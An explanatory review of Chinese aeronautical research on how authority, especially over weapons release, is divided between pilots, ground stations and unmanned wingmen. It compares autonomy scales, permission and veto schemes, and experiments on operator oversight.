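# Chinese aeronautical research on dividing authority between pilots and unmanned wingmen

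## What it means to share authority with an unmanned wingman

An unmanned wingman is a combat drone that flies with a crewed aircraft and takes tasks from its crew. Engineers call the wider practice of crewed and uncrewed aircraft carrying out a mission together manned-unmanned teaming. Chinese universities, military academies and aircraft institutes have published papers on it for well over a decade. Many propose a way to split a mission's work between a pilot and the software on the drones, and some add rules for changing the split in flight.

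A pilot and an unmanned wingman have to divide authority as well as work. Authority is the right to make or approve a given decision, and one of them can hold it while the other does the work. For example, a drone can plan an entire attack while the pilot keeps the authority to approve it. This difference matters most for weapons release, the decision to fire at a particular target.

### Too little attention to approve everything

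Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* that most drones are controlled from the ground, and that some still need two or more operators for the aircraft and its payload. They argue that ground stations cannot keep up with a fast-changing battlefield and that control will have to move to a crewed aircraft nearby. The pilot of that aircraft then takes on work that used to occupy several people, while also flying the aircraft and trying to survive.

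Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Assessment Method of Pilot Situation Awareness in Manned/Unmanned-Aerial-Vehicles Team*, put this problem into a formula. They treat attention as a budget that the pilot spreads over four kinds of information: the state of the fighter, the battlefield, the results of decisions and the results of tasks. The share that item *i* receives is

$$f_i = \frac{B_i\,p_i\,\mu_i\,S_i\,E_i^{-1}}{\sum_j B_j\,p_j\,\mu_j\,S_j\,E_j^{-1}}$$

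where *B* is the probability that the item occurs, *μ* its importance, *p* the probability that the pilot judges that importance correctly, *S* its prominence on the display and *E* the effort of moving eyes or head to read it. All the shares add up to one, so whatever one item gains the others lose. From each share the authors work out how likely the pilot is to notice the item, understand it and predict from it, and they add the results into a single awareness score.

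The calculation covered five control modes. Full manual control scored 0.32 and command control 0.375. Consent management, which usually means that the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, scored highest at 0.473. Exception management, where the machine goes ahead unless the pilot objects, scored 0.395, and fully independent drones scored zero.

This is a decent statement of the problem but weak evidence for any solution. No pilot took part, and the researchers chose the inputs themselves. Independent drones score zero because the researchers set that mode's information inputs to zero. The formula also has no term for the number of drones, which is presumably what makes the job hard.

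Designers outside China make much the same assumptions. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) present a German Aerospace Center design for running several drones from a fighter cockpit. They expect many systems to act with high automation or autonomously while people set objectives and priorities. If the pilot cannot approve every action, somebody has to choose which approvals to drop.

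### Assigning, performing, approving

Papers on teaming often conflate task allocation, function allocation and the division of authority. Task allocation determines which aircraft does which task or attacks which target. Function allocation determines whether a human or a machine does a given piece of work, such as ranking the targets. The division of authority determines who may approve the result.

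Task allocation has the largest technical literature, and researchers can study it without addressing the other two. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, a review by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), compares the available algorithms on solution quality, speed, robustness and ease of design. Centralised optimisation gives good overall solutions but copes badly with large, random, changing battles. Distributed methods such as auctions, in which the aircraft bid for tasks, respond faster but find poorer overall solutions, partly because today's drones have little computing power. The choice of algorithm does not determine who has authority, because an auction can match a drone to a target whether or not a pilot has to confirm the match.

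Performing a task and approving it are separate roles, as drone landings show. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) lists three ways to land a drone: the operator flies it down by remote control, the drone lands itself and nobody can intervene, or the drone lands itself and the operator can disconnect the autopilot. The drone does the same work in the last two, which differ only in the operator's right to stop it. Some designs put such differences on a scale, assigning each task one of four authorization levels: manual, permission, veto or autonomous.

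### Stages of a decision

Chinese authors usually describe air combat using the American fighter pilot John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop. Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Analysis on the Evolution of Air Combat Mode*, call it the basic criterion of air combat, and Lv and colleagues organise their list of key technologies around it. For example, a drone's receiver picks up a radar signal (observe), software works out the radar's type and range (orient), a person or a program picks a response (decide), and the drone turns away (act). The turn changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed, so each request for a pilot's approval can seem like a harmful delay.

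Human-factors researchers use a similar division for a different purpose. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offer a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The "type" of automation is the stage it supports: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying out an action. Each stage has its own "level", from fully manual to fully automatic. Calling a drone "highly autonomous" therefore leaves out which stages are automated and how far, since the same aircraft may collect data without help and still need a person for every choice.

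### Who may change the arrangement

A team also needs a rule for whether the levels can change during a mission. If a radar switches on near a drone's planned route, for example, somebody must work out a detour and somebody must accept it.

Under a fixed allocation, the designers settle both points before the aircraft flies. For example, the drone computes each detour and the pilot must approve it. Under an adjustable allocation (often called "adaptable"), the pilot can change the setting in the air, keeping approval during quiet parts of the flight and letting the drone take detours without it when a fight begins. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) gives the ordinary autopilot as an example, because its operator can raise or lower the level of automation at any time. Under an adaptive allocation, the system makes the change itself. If software detects that the pilot is overloaded, or that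 the radar has begun tracking the drone, the drone starts taking detours without the pilot's approval.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, say can be a critical event, measured performance, body signals, a model that predicts when the operator will struggle, or a mixture of these. Planners can tie event triggers to tactics in advance, but such triggers don't reflect how the operator is coping. Performance measures do, but they lag by tens of seconds to many minutes. Body signals react faster, though in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the equipment would survive field use.

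The same authors report a simulated reconnaissance mission in which people supervised a drone and a ground robot. In one condition, automatic target recognition came on only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a situation map. Those operators later noticed more changes than operators whose automation ran regardless of their performance, and both groups did better than operators without automation. So adaptive switching can help, at least in a laboratory and for target recognition, but the experiment did not involve handing over decisions to fire.

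The right to change the allocation is itself a kind of authority. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this invocation authority, and designers can give it to the human, to the computer, or to both through mutual suggestions and approvals. Switching gives the operator one more job, but if the system does it, the operator may lose track of what the system is doing. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early systems either ask permission before automation takes over or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. They make an exception for responses that protect the crew, which the system may start without permission. These safeguards apply to the handover, so a pilot who can veto handing detours over to the automation may have no veto over any particular detour afterwards.

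### The steps of an attack

Rerouting leaves a fair amount of room for error, but an attack leaves less and has at least five steps. Detection occurs when a sensor registers an object. Identification is the judgement of what the object is, for instance a hostile fighter rather than a friendly one or an airliner. Target assignment is the choice of which aircraft will attack it. Weapons release is the decision to fire, and guidance steers the weapon after launch.

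These steps can pass to the machine separately and out of order. Guidance was automated early, and many air-to-air missiles steer themselves with their own seekers after a pilot fires them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the American THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, as highly automated in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, while a human controls execution. The Chinese review *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* sorts decisions into *human-led*, *machine-led* and *joint*. Each category can describe one step of such a system, but none of them describes the whole attack.

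Target assignment and weapon release should also be kept apart because they involve different decisions. Assignment is the optimisation problem of matching each target on a list to the aircraft best placed to deal with it, so someone must already have decided what belongs on the list. Release depends on whether the force may and should attack a particular object at that moment, given the rules of engagement, the commander's intentions and anything that has changed since the list was drawn up. A paper that has drones assign targets does not thereby give them authority to release weapons, even if its simulation runs straight from assignment to a hit.

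Even when the pilot keeps authority over weapon release, a wrong recommendation from the machine can still lead to a wrong decision. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise, participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and a friendly unit to engage it. Some saw a plain list of possible pairings with distances and similar facts. Others got recommendations as a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Wrong ones sharply reduced accuracy in all three forms, while people with the plain list had no such drop. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, apparently because people stop checking an aid that seldom fails.

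The task was a ground battle on a computer screen, and results may differ in a fighter cockpit. But it resembled target assignment, and the finding suggests that a pilot who approves shots from a machine-ranked list can have full authority over weapons release and still approve the machine's errors. The paper advises that where lives are at stake, the human should take part in the steps leading up to the decision as well as make it.

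### Who publishes, and what their papers can prove

Much of the Chinese work on dividing decisions comes from a few institutions. At Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, Chen Jun's group developed "limited intervention", in which drones decide for themselves and the pilot steps in only at chosen points. Zhong Yun and Yao Peiyang of the Air Force Engineering University, also in Xi'an, model how a crewed aircraft and its drones reach decisions together. *Interactive cooperative decision-making of manned-unmanned aerial vehicle combat system based on HFCM* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2021) is a recent example. Niu Yifeng and Shen Lincheng work at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, and Lv and colleagues cite their 2019 survey for the idea that a drone could become the crewed aircraft's equal partner. Lv's group, at Beihang University in Beijing, describes a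 software agent that sits between the crewed aircraft and the drone's autonomous system and adjusts how much control each side has. The institutes of AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, add an aircraft builder's perspective.

Little of this literature deals with authority. Lv and colleagues judge that Chinese research on human-machine interaction is at an early stage, with little theory and little practical application. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) observe in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision* that most research on drone air combat assumes the drones manoeuvre fully autonomously, and that work on drones under limited supervision is rare.

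Open papers can show how engineers divide up a mission, which functions they list separately, and which conditions move a function from human to machine in their models, but not what software flies on Chinese aircraft or what orders Chinese pilots have. Even senior insiders write about concepts without discussing actual programmes. The Global Times correspondent Zhang noted in *战斗机进入“智能为王”时代,权威专家眼中的未来战机什么样* that a widely read article on future fighters by Yang Wei, chief designer of the J-20 fighter, discussed the OODA loop and the relation between autonomy and human-machine teaming but left out China's own fighter programmes entirely. Official statements, such as China's position on autonomous weapons, also do not reveal what a given programme does.

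When a paper doesn't mention pilot approval of weapons release, its authors may take approval for granted, leave it to military doctrine, or assume there is none. In the abstract of *有人/无人机混合编队有限干预式协同决策*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2015) give the lead aircraft three ways to intervene and report that this lightens its control load, but they do not mention weapons release. The phrase "limited intervention" in the title could describe a pilot who approves every shot or one who approves none.

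### Four questions for each model

Four questions make it possible to compare models that use different mathematics and different vocabulary.

1. **Is weapons release a separate function?** If a model folds release into "attack" or "decide", whoever holds that function holds the trigger. Such a model has no way to represent a pilot who delegates everything except firing.
2. **Can its level change?** A designer may list release separately and then fix it at one setting for good, or let it move along the same scale as navigation.
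3. **What triggers the change?** If only the pilot's order can move release to the machine, a human decision stands behind every transfer. A workload threshold would move it when the pilot is busiest and least likely to notice.
4. **What happens if the pilot does not answer or the link fails?** Under a permission rule, silence means no. Under a veto rule, silence means yes once the time limit has run out.

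A drone that receives no message from its pilot may be unable to tell whether the pilot is busy or the data link is jammed. Under a veto rule, where the drone acts unless the pilot objects, it would treat silence caused by enemy jamming as consent unless it also checked that the link was working. Lv and colleagues list broken communications among the main challenges for manned-unmanned teams and describe research on handling unexpected events in such teams as very scarce.

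## Chinese scales for how much of the drone the pilot controls

Chinese reviews grade manned-unmanned teams on two kinds of scale. One measures how much of the drone the crewed aircraft's pilot controls, and the other measures how much the drone can do on its own. The two are easy to confuse because the reviews use "level" and "control" for both, and a higher number means a more advanced team in both cases. Moving up a pilot-control scale usually means that the pilot takes over something a ground operator used to do, while moving up an autonomy scale means that the drone needs less from both the pilot and the operator.

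### From the video feed to the landing

In a review comparing task-allocation algorithms, Zhang and colleagues also sort whole teams into five levels. The "information domain" column of their table covers what passes between the two aircraft. At level 1, they exchange data through a ground station. At level 2, the crewed aircraft receives the drone's data directly. The crewed aircraft controls the drone's payload (sensors and other onboard equipment) at level 3, its flight at level 4, and its launch and recovery at level 5.

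NATO has almost the same scale in STANAG 4586, a standard that helps one unit's control station work with another unit's drone. *Interoperability Levels*, a briefing slide on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists five levels: (1) indirect receipt of secondary data, (2) direct receipt of payload data, (3) control of the payload, (4) control of the air vehicle, and (5) launch and recovery. From level 3 upwards, each level explicitly includes the one below. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2009 Chinese introduction to the standard, so the resemblance is presumably deliberate.

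Foreign trials listed in the Chinese research illustrate how the levels work in practice. A 2008 American project tested sending drone video to Apache helicopters, which corresponds roughly to level 2. In another trial, from 2013, an Apache used a two-way data link to control both the route and the payload of an MQ-1 drone, which covers levels 3 and 4.

NATO wrote the standard with lending drones in mind. Levels 3 to 5 assume that someone outside the drone's own unit is operating the drone or its payload, and the glossary defines "aircraft handover" as the transfer of control from one controlling authority to another. The levels therefore show which people have control. A drone at level 4 may fly itself between waypoints or follow the pilot's every stick movement. The standard also does not specify the concept of operations, the plan for who should control what and when.

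NATO's message formats for payloads cover cameras, radar, communications relays and "stores", a category that includes weapons. A pilot with payload control could therefore have some control over a drone's missiles while somebody else flies it. But level 3 covers both a pilot who can only point the camera and one who can fire, and none of the five levels deals specifically with weapons release. Zhang and colleagues write only "payload" in their scale and don't mention weapons. They come closest when they refer to the team's combined destructive effect, but they grade it by the range of environments it can cope with and don't say who fires.

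Their table has a further complication. In a column headed "physical domain", the drone's own abilities grow from row to row:

- At level 1 it follows a fully structured control scheme.
- At level 2 it copes with uncertainty, diagnoses its own faults and reconfigures itself around them.
- At level 3 it makes decisions and replans its mission as the situation changes.
- At level 4 it cooperates with other drones or systems.
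- At level 5 it learns for itself and can organise itself within a swarm.

This is a scale of autonomy, and it shares its row numbers with the scale of pilot control. Zhang and colleagues may mean that better teams have more of both, but the two need not rise together. A pilot could have full control of a very simple drone's flight but receive only video from a very capable one. When both are high, the table doesn't specify whether the pilot or the drone prevails in a disagreement. For example, the drone might replan its mission, as level 3 allows, while the pilot, who controls its flight at level 4, prefers the old route.

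### Handing weapons to the pilot

An article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, is more explicit about weapons. The news site Huanqiu reprinted it in December 2021 under the title *有人/无人机如何协同作战* ("How manned and unmanned aircraft fight together"). According to the article, crewed aircraft and drones currently coordinate through the drone's control station and sometimes several levels of command above it, which is too slow for air combat. The article describes three forms of cooperation, in order of difficulty.

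In the simplest form, a control station in the rear directs everything the drone does, and the pilot receives images and data straight from the drone. This needs only a communications link between the two aircraft, and the newspaper calls it the most widely used form.

In the intermediate form, the rear station still flies the drone, but the pilot may, "according to authorization", assign tasks to its sensors and control its weapon systems. The drone can then serve as a "flying ammunition depot" for the crewed aircraft. The newspaper describes this as separating control of the payload from control of the drone itself, and granting the pilot payload control at a suitable moment. A pilot can control the payloads of several drones at once, and several pilots can take turns controlling the payload of a single drone.

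In the most advanced form, the rear station controls the takeoff and then hands command to the pilot, or the crewed aircraft releases the drone in flight and controls it from the start. One or more crewed aircraft fly with several drones in a single formation that can provide air defence or attack targets on land and at sea. The drones need some ability to act by themselves. The rear station monitors and intervenes if necessary.

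The three ladders line up fairly well:

| What the pilot can do | NATO | Zhang and colleagues | PLA Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get drone data through a ground station | Level 1 | Level 1 | Current practice, which it criticises |
| Receive the data directly | Level 2 | Level 2 | Simplest form |
| Control the payload | Level 3, with weapons among the possible payloads | Level 3, no mention of weapons | Intermediate form, with weapon control if authorised |
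| Control the flight | Level 4 | Level 4 | Most advanced form |
| Control launch and recovery | Level 5 | Level 5 | Launch only, when the crewed aircraft releases the drone |

Of the Chinese schemes here, the intermediate form comes closest to treating weapons separately. But "weapon system control" is broader than weapons release, and could cover choosing and preparing a missile as well as firing it. The newspaper doesn't explain whether one authorization covers a whole mission or a single shot, or who gives it, although the rear station or a commander behind it seems likely. It is fairly clear that people on the ground transfer control of the weapons to someone in a cockpit, and that the drone gains no right to fire.

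The most advanced form is vaguer about weapons release, because it transfers command of the whole drone without mentioning weapons separately. Lv and colleagues summarise a model of an air-to-air strike that doesn't mention release separately either. A command centre draws up the battle plan, a ground station plans the drone's mission in advance, and the crewed aircraft controls the drone for "detection and attack" once both aircraft have reached the combat area. The pilot therefore controls the phase that includes weapons release, but the summary doesn't establish whether each shot needs the pilot's order.

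If the link fails and the pilot stops responding, a person at the rear ground station may still be able to take over, which is a better fallback than a drone working from a timer. But the ground station needs its own working link, and jamming that cuts off the pilot may well cut off the station too. The newspaper gives no procedure for that case. It also predicts that all three forms will remain in use side by side, so even an advanced force would sometimes have a ground crew flying the drone while a pilot controls its weapons.

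### When the pilot becomes the assistant

Lv and colleagues divide teams of crewed aircraft and drones into three structures according to how autonomous the drones are. In a fully centralised team, the drone supports the crewed aircraft. In a "limited centralised" team, the crewed aircraft helps the drone make decisions. In a decentralised team, the drone can decide for itself, and the two aircraft are equals with complementary strengths.

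The limited centralised team reverses the usual roles, since the drone is the one deciding and the pilot assists. It's a pity that the review gives the arrangement only a few words, because "helps" could mean that the pilot supplies information, corrects a plan or has the last word. Calling the aircraft equals raises a similar problem. Two equal partners who disagree about a target need some way to settle it, and the classification doesn't include one. Lv and colleagues themselves judge that crewed aircraft and drones are still far apart in intelligence, so equality is at best a goal. (*有人-无人机协同技术研究*, by Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), proposes a hybrid of central and distributed control instead.)

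Their planning architecture gets closer to the mechanics. It is an example of a "human on the loop" design, in which a person supervises a process that can run without waiting for approval at each step. The pilot, the decision aid in the crewed aircraft and the drone's own software all have some freedom to act. Three layers of software agents connect them:

- One layer communicates with the pilot.
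- One coordinates the plans of several drones.
- One deals with the drones' autonomous systems and "adaptively" adjusts the control authority of the two sides.

Lv and colleagues give no rule for the adjustment. They don't name a quantity that the software measures, a threshold at which authority moves, or any decision that must stay with the pilot, and they don't say whether the pilot has to agree to a change. A German system they cite does have a trigger, the crew's workload, and Chen Jun's "limited intervention" is an attempt to calculate the pilot's involvement.

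The two sides are most naturally read as the pilot and the drone, but the wording could also mean the crewed aircraft's software and the drone's software, because the layer that adjusts authority interacts with the drone and a different layer interacts with the pilot. In that case, authority might move from one program to the other without the pilot noticing. The architecture covers task allocation and route planning, and its description doesn't mention weapons release.

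Lv and colleagues also describe a way of controlling a group that the ladders can't easily express. In "pinning control", commands go to a few well-chosen members and the rest follow through their connections with one another. For a group of *N* aircraft in which only the first *l* receive commands, the motion of each commanded aircraft is

$$\dot{x}_i = f(t,x_i) + c\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,\Gamma x_j + u_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,l$$

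*x* is the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed, and *f* describes how it would move by itself. The sum is the influence of the other aircraft, where *a* indicates which aircraft are connected, *c* is the strength of the connection, and Γ determines which parts of the state affect each other. *u* is the outside command. Aircraft that receive no outside command follow the same equation without *u*. Earlier work by members of the group relates the number of aircraft that need commands to the pattern and strength of the connections.

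A pilot might therefore steer ten drones by commanding two. Those two would be at level 4 on NATO's scale, but the other eight are hard to place, since the pilot influences their flight without sending them anything. A pilot can thus control a formation without controlling most of the aircraft in it. The mathematics concerns motion in general networks and does not imply that permission to fire would pass from one drone to the next.

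The same researchers report a method for coordinating a group over a channel with only one bit of bandwidth. This would help with a badly degraded link, but not a lost one.

### What the drone can do in the pilot's place

Scales of autonomy grade the drone and mostly leave out the ground operator and the pilot. The foreword *走向智能自主的无人机控制技术* ("Towards intelligent and autonomous drone control") by Zhao (2017), a drone specialist formerly at a Chinese air force test base, describes the American scale that many engineers use. The US Air Force Research Laboratory based it on the OODA loop in 2002 and gave it ten levels, from remote piloting to full autonomy. Zhao judged that flight-control systems had already reached parts of level 6, because they could diagnose faults in components, reconfigure themselves and replan a route on board in real time. Zhang and colleagues put much the same abilities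 in their "physical domain" column.

Zhao calls full autonomy the ultimate goal and expects drones to determine on their own how to carry out a mission, which would greatly change today's systems built around ground stations. This would transfer control from humans to machines, whereas on NATO's scale control passes from a ground station to a pilot or another unit.

Chen Zongji, Wei and colleagues (2011) adapted the American scale for China in *UAV Autonomous Control Levels and System Structure*. They argue that a drone's level should match the intelligent pilot behaviour it can replace, so they rank the kinds of intelligent behaviour involved in human control and review the American levels against that ranking. They drop the eighth, distributed control, because they don't regard it as an intelligent activity in its own right, and rename the remaining nine to reflect their military uses.

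The scale is more consistent without distributed control, which describes how a group of aircraft is organised. Even a fairly unintelligent drone can belong to a group with no leader. *Development of high performance collaborative combat UAVs* (Wang, 2024) also discusses autonomy versus coordination and distributed versus centralised control as separate design choices.

Chen Zongji and colleagues don't list the nine levels or mention weapons release in their abstract. Names that reflect military uses might include "attack", but that wouldn't necessarily mean a drone was allowed to attack without approval, since the scale grades only what a drone is able to do in a pilot's place.

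Engineers also use autonomy levels as a performance specification. In *Analysis of Key Capabilities and Technologies for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, Zhan, Jia and colleagues (2024) of the National University of Defense Technology and the Air Force Early Warning Academy list requirements for future combat drones. They want an autonomy level above 5, a frontal radar cross-section of 0.001 to 0.005 square metres and a maximum load of 11 to 15 g. A minimum autonomy level belongs in such a list because it describes the aircraft itself, whereas the right to fire could change between two flights of the same aircraft.

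A drone could therefore score highly for autonomy and still fly under PLA Daily's intermediate arrangement, in which a ground crew controls its flight and a pilot controls its weapons. Its software might find a target, identify it and calculate the best moment to shoot. The designer has to specify separately whether the drone then waits for the pilot before firing.

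## The 2008 simulation that set an authorization level for weapons

*The Simulation of the Human-Machine Partnership in UCAV Operation* (Luan, Xue and Song, 2008) describes an early Chinese design for a control station from which one person supervises three unmanned combat air vehicles (UCAVs). Each task in the mission, including weapons authorization, has one of four levels, and rules govern how the levels change. Luan, Xue and Song, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, presented the work at an aeronautics congress in Anchorage.

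The operator in the simulation sits at a control station rather than in a fighter. Crewed aircraft take part in the simulated attack, but the paper doesn't describe any link between their crews and the drones. The authors do want the station's software to work on the ground, in the air or at sea, so the same four levels could serve a pilot with unmanned wingmen. That pilot would also be flying an aircraft and would presumably respond to the drones more slowly.

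Luan and colleagues expect control to pass to the drones eventually. Human control needs a data link, which costs money and gives the enemy something to attack. It also needs trained operators, whose mistakes can lose aircraft. They think a control station in a complex battle would need more bandwidth than it could get. For now they still want a person in the loop, because people are flexible, because international law and the rules of engagement call for somebody responsible, and because no one has yet shown that drones behave acceptably.

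Zhang, Song and Hou had described the engineering problem in an earlier paper from the same university, *Cognitive-engineering-based study on key technology of UCAV system*. They listed workload matching and dynamic function allocation (reassigning functions between the human and the machine during a mission) among the difficulties of such systems, and found no mature theory for them. Song worked on both papers.

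### Manual, permission, veto, autonomous

The four levels differ in who draws up a plan and in what follows if the operator stays silent.

| Level | Who proposes the plan | What the operator can do | If the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | Controls both the plan and its execution | Nothing happens |
| Permission | The drone | Accept or reject | The drone waits |
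| Veto | The drone | Accept or reject within a time limit | The drone carries out the plan |
| Autonomous | The drone | No approval needed | The drone carries out the plan |

For example, if a radar switches on ahead of a drone at the veto level, the drone plans a detour and requests approval, but takes the detour anyway when the time limit expires.

Permission and veto look almost identical on a screen. The drone does the same planning and the operator has the same two choices, so the operator would notice a difference only when an answer is late or missing. Luan and colleagues think veto suits the relationship between people and drones very well, but they recognise its risks and want the designers to specify in advance which tasks may use it.

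### British and American sources

The Chinese paper takes most of this from abroad. It associates the four levels with the X-45, an American experimental combat drone, and cites a 2001 paper by Elmore, Dunlap and Campbell on software for unmanned aircraft. A test flight in February 2005 shows how such levels can differ between tasks. According to the Air Force Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*, two X-45As on patrol received an alert about a target and determined which had the better position, fuel load and simulated weapons for the attack. One changed course, and a pilot on the ground then gave consent to attack a simulated anti-aircraft site. In the Chinese paper's terms, target assignment was autonomous and the attack needed permission.

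An American test bed had a separate scale for weapons before the Chinese simulation did. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes its separate levels for four operator tasks: allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control. The levels run from manual through intermediate settings to fully autonomous.

The British influence shows in the paper's title, which nearly repeats that of a paper it cites, White's *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations* (2001). White, who worked at the defence research company QinetiQ, argued that operators would need a command interface with variable autonomy, and that how decisions are shared depends on political constraints as well as the drone's intelligence. White also singled out weapons release authorisation as an issue for such a partnership.

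White in turn drew on British research for fast-jet cockpits. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, explains the central scheme of that research, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), which has six levels. At one level, the computer gives advice and acts only "if authorised", which corresponds to permission. At the next, it acts unless the pilot revokes the action, which corresponds to veto. At two lower levels, which the Chinese scheme lacks, the computer only advises the pilot.

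PACT treats each setting as a contract. Before the flight, the pilot agrees which level a task starts at, which other levels it may move to and what will trigger the move. In one example, the release of chaff, metallic strips that confuse radar, is fully automatic by default. If less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the level can drop to "acts unless revoked", advice only or full pilot control, but not to the other two levels. The pilot can look up the conditions in the cockpit. A comparable contract for weapons would settle most of the questions that the Chinese paper leaves open.

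### Plans, commands and the shift protocol

The station sends each drone a *mission list*, a file of route points and tasks. The drone flies and adjusts itself according to this list, so the operator doesn't steer it in normal flight. Separate plans cover navigation, sensors, weapons, system monitoring and authorization levels. The drone therefore seems to carry a copy of its authority settings, which would let it keep applying them after it loses contact.

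What Luan and colleagues call the "task authorization and shift protocol" is a large collection of rules that decide which functions and commands take priority, so that the people, the station and the drones don't work against one another. The order is as follows:

1. **Direct commands** from the station come first, because an operator sends them in an emergency and they need immediate execution.
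2. **Plans made at the control station** come next. The station combines the drone's data with information from satellites and from air, ground and naval bases, so it should have the fuller picture.
3. **Plans made on board** come last. The authors regard them as incomplete emergency measures, such as a manoeuvre to avoid a threat.

A drone might plan a left turn to avoid a radar while the station, which has data on a missile battery to the left, plans a right turn. The drone turns right. If the operator then orders it to climb straight ahead, it climbs. This arrangement is sensible as long as the station's information is current. But a drone that has just detected a missile launch may have information the station lacks, and the paper doesn't explain how the drone's emergency manoeuvre would then take priority.

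The ranking settles conflicts between messages. An operator's "no" overrides the drone's plan if it arrives in time, but the ranking has no effect when no message arrives.

Both people and software can change the levels. The operator sets a level for each task before the mission. During the flight, a program called the task manager assigns tasks and changes how they are executed, for instance when communications drop out or the drone meets an event it can't handle. The operator can also reassign tasks through the control station, within the limits of the protocol. Those limits depend on international obligations and on how autonomous the drones are. The paper does not exempt weapons from the task manager's control, which may be an oversight, given its caution about weapons elsewhere.

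### An attack on an island

In the simulated mission, three drones take off from one base with two guided missiles each. Together with crewed aircraft, they attack an island's air defences, which consist of one fire direction centre, three radars and eight surface-to-air missile installations. The centre and the radars are the primary targets. The drones have six missiles for these four targets and must avoid being detected or attacked.

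A commander oversees three operators, though the simulation mainly covers one operator with three drones. The authors broke the mission down into goals and then into smaller steps, with the help of subject experts, and divided the work in three:

- The drones handle communication and flight control.
- The operator and the drones share the monitoring of the battlefield and the aircraft, the detection and identification of targets, the planning of tasks and tactical decisions.
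- The commander and the operator hold weapon authorization, under the rules of engagement.

The analysis lists "authorizing weapon" as a separate goal from detecting, tracking, identifying and validating targets. An operator can therefore delegate the search for a radar without delegating the decision to fire at it. It is less clear how the commander and the operator divide that decision. The commander might approve a list of targets and leave each shot to the operator, or both might have to agree every time.

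People authorize the use of weapons, but they share the work of identifying targets with the drones, so a drone's mistake can still lead them to approve a wrong shot.

### "Manual and rarely veto"

Luan and colleagues write that the protocol must specify which tasks can use veto, and they give the example that weapon authorization "is manual and rarely veto". The English is rough, but it most naturally means that a human normally controls the shot from start to finish, with some exceptions.

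In those exceptions, the drone proposes an attack and fires if the operator doesn't veto it within the time limit, so it can launch a missile although nobody has decided to fire at that target. A person may have chosen the veto level for weapons earlier, and could have stopped the shot. But the paper allows the decision to fire to pass to the machine in rare cases, which it doesn't define. An operator might choose the veto level when a missile site is about to fire on the formation, but the paper gives no such example. It also gives no upper limit on how long the setting may last and no length for the time window.

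It is odd that the sentence doesn't mention permission, which seems the obvious setting for weapons because the drone could prepare a shot and wait for approval, as the X-45A did. Moving directly from manual to veto changes two things at once, because the drone starts proposing the shots and silence starts to count as approval.

Elsewhere the paper describes something that looks very much like permission. While the link works, the drone sends its target data, navigation plans and "attack plans" to the station and waits for the operator's response. Perhaps the attack plan needs permission and the final release is manual, so the operator acts twice. Or perhaps "manual" loosely means any shot that a human has to order. Both readings leave the human in charge of the normal case, but they differ in how much of the attack the drone has already worked out before the human sees it.

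### What a ten-second veto is worth

How much control a veto gives depends on how quickly the operator responds. The following numbers are invented, because the paper contains neither a time limit nor any response times for weapons. Suppose that the veto window lasts *w* seconds and that response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* seconds. The share of requests still unanswered when the window closes is

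$$P(T>w)=e^{-w/m}$$

With a window of 10 seconds and a mean response time of 6 seconds, about 19 percent of requests go unanswered. If the operator gets busier and the mean rises to 12 seconds, the share rises to about 43 percent. Suppose also that the drones make one request for each of their six missiles:

| Mean response time | Unanswered within 10 seconds | Average number of missiles fired without an answer | Window needed to leave only 1 percent unanswered |
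|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 19% | 1.1 of 6 | 28 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 43% | 2.6 of 6 | 55 seconds |

Both rows use the "veto" level with the same settings, but the machine makes more than twice as many of the final decisions in the second row. The level's name alone is therefore a poor guide to who is really deciding. To keep the operator's influence constant, a designer would have to lengthen the window as the workload rose, but a 55-second window would lose much of the speed that makes veto attractive.

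An exponential distribution is a simplification. It includes some nearly instant answers, which nobody can give to a serious question, and it treats each request separately, although three drones might send requests at the same moment. Shots that follow unanswered requests also aren't necessarily mistakes, since the operator might have approved many of them. If the drones needed permission to shoot, they would hold fire while waiting for the same slow operator and might miss their chance.

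An American experiment tested a weapons veto with human operators on a similar mission. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 participants each supervise four simulated drones against enemy air defences. Three participants used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired automatically once they had reached the assigned target within the permitted time. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each of these actions so that the operator could stop it.

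Occasionally, a chat message cancelled a target, and the operator had to notice the message and prevent the attack. Across all four versions, participants destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busy ones, a statistically significant difference. Participants with the veto destroyed more cancelled targets than those with the two intermediate versions. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the participants with the veto had come to rely on the computer and stopped checking its shots against the latest orders.

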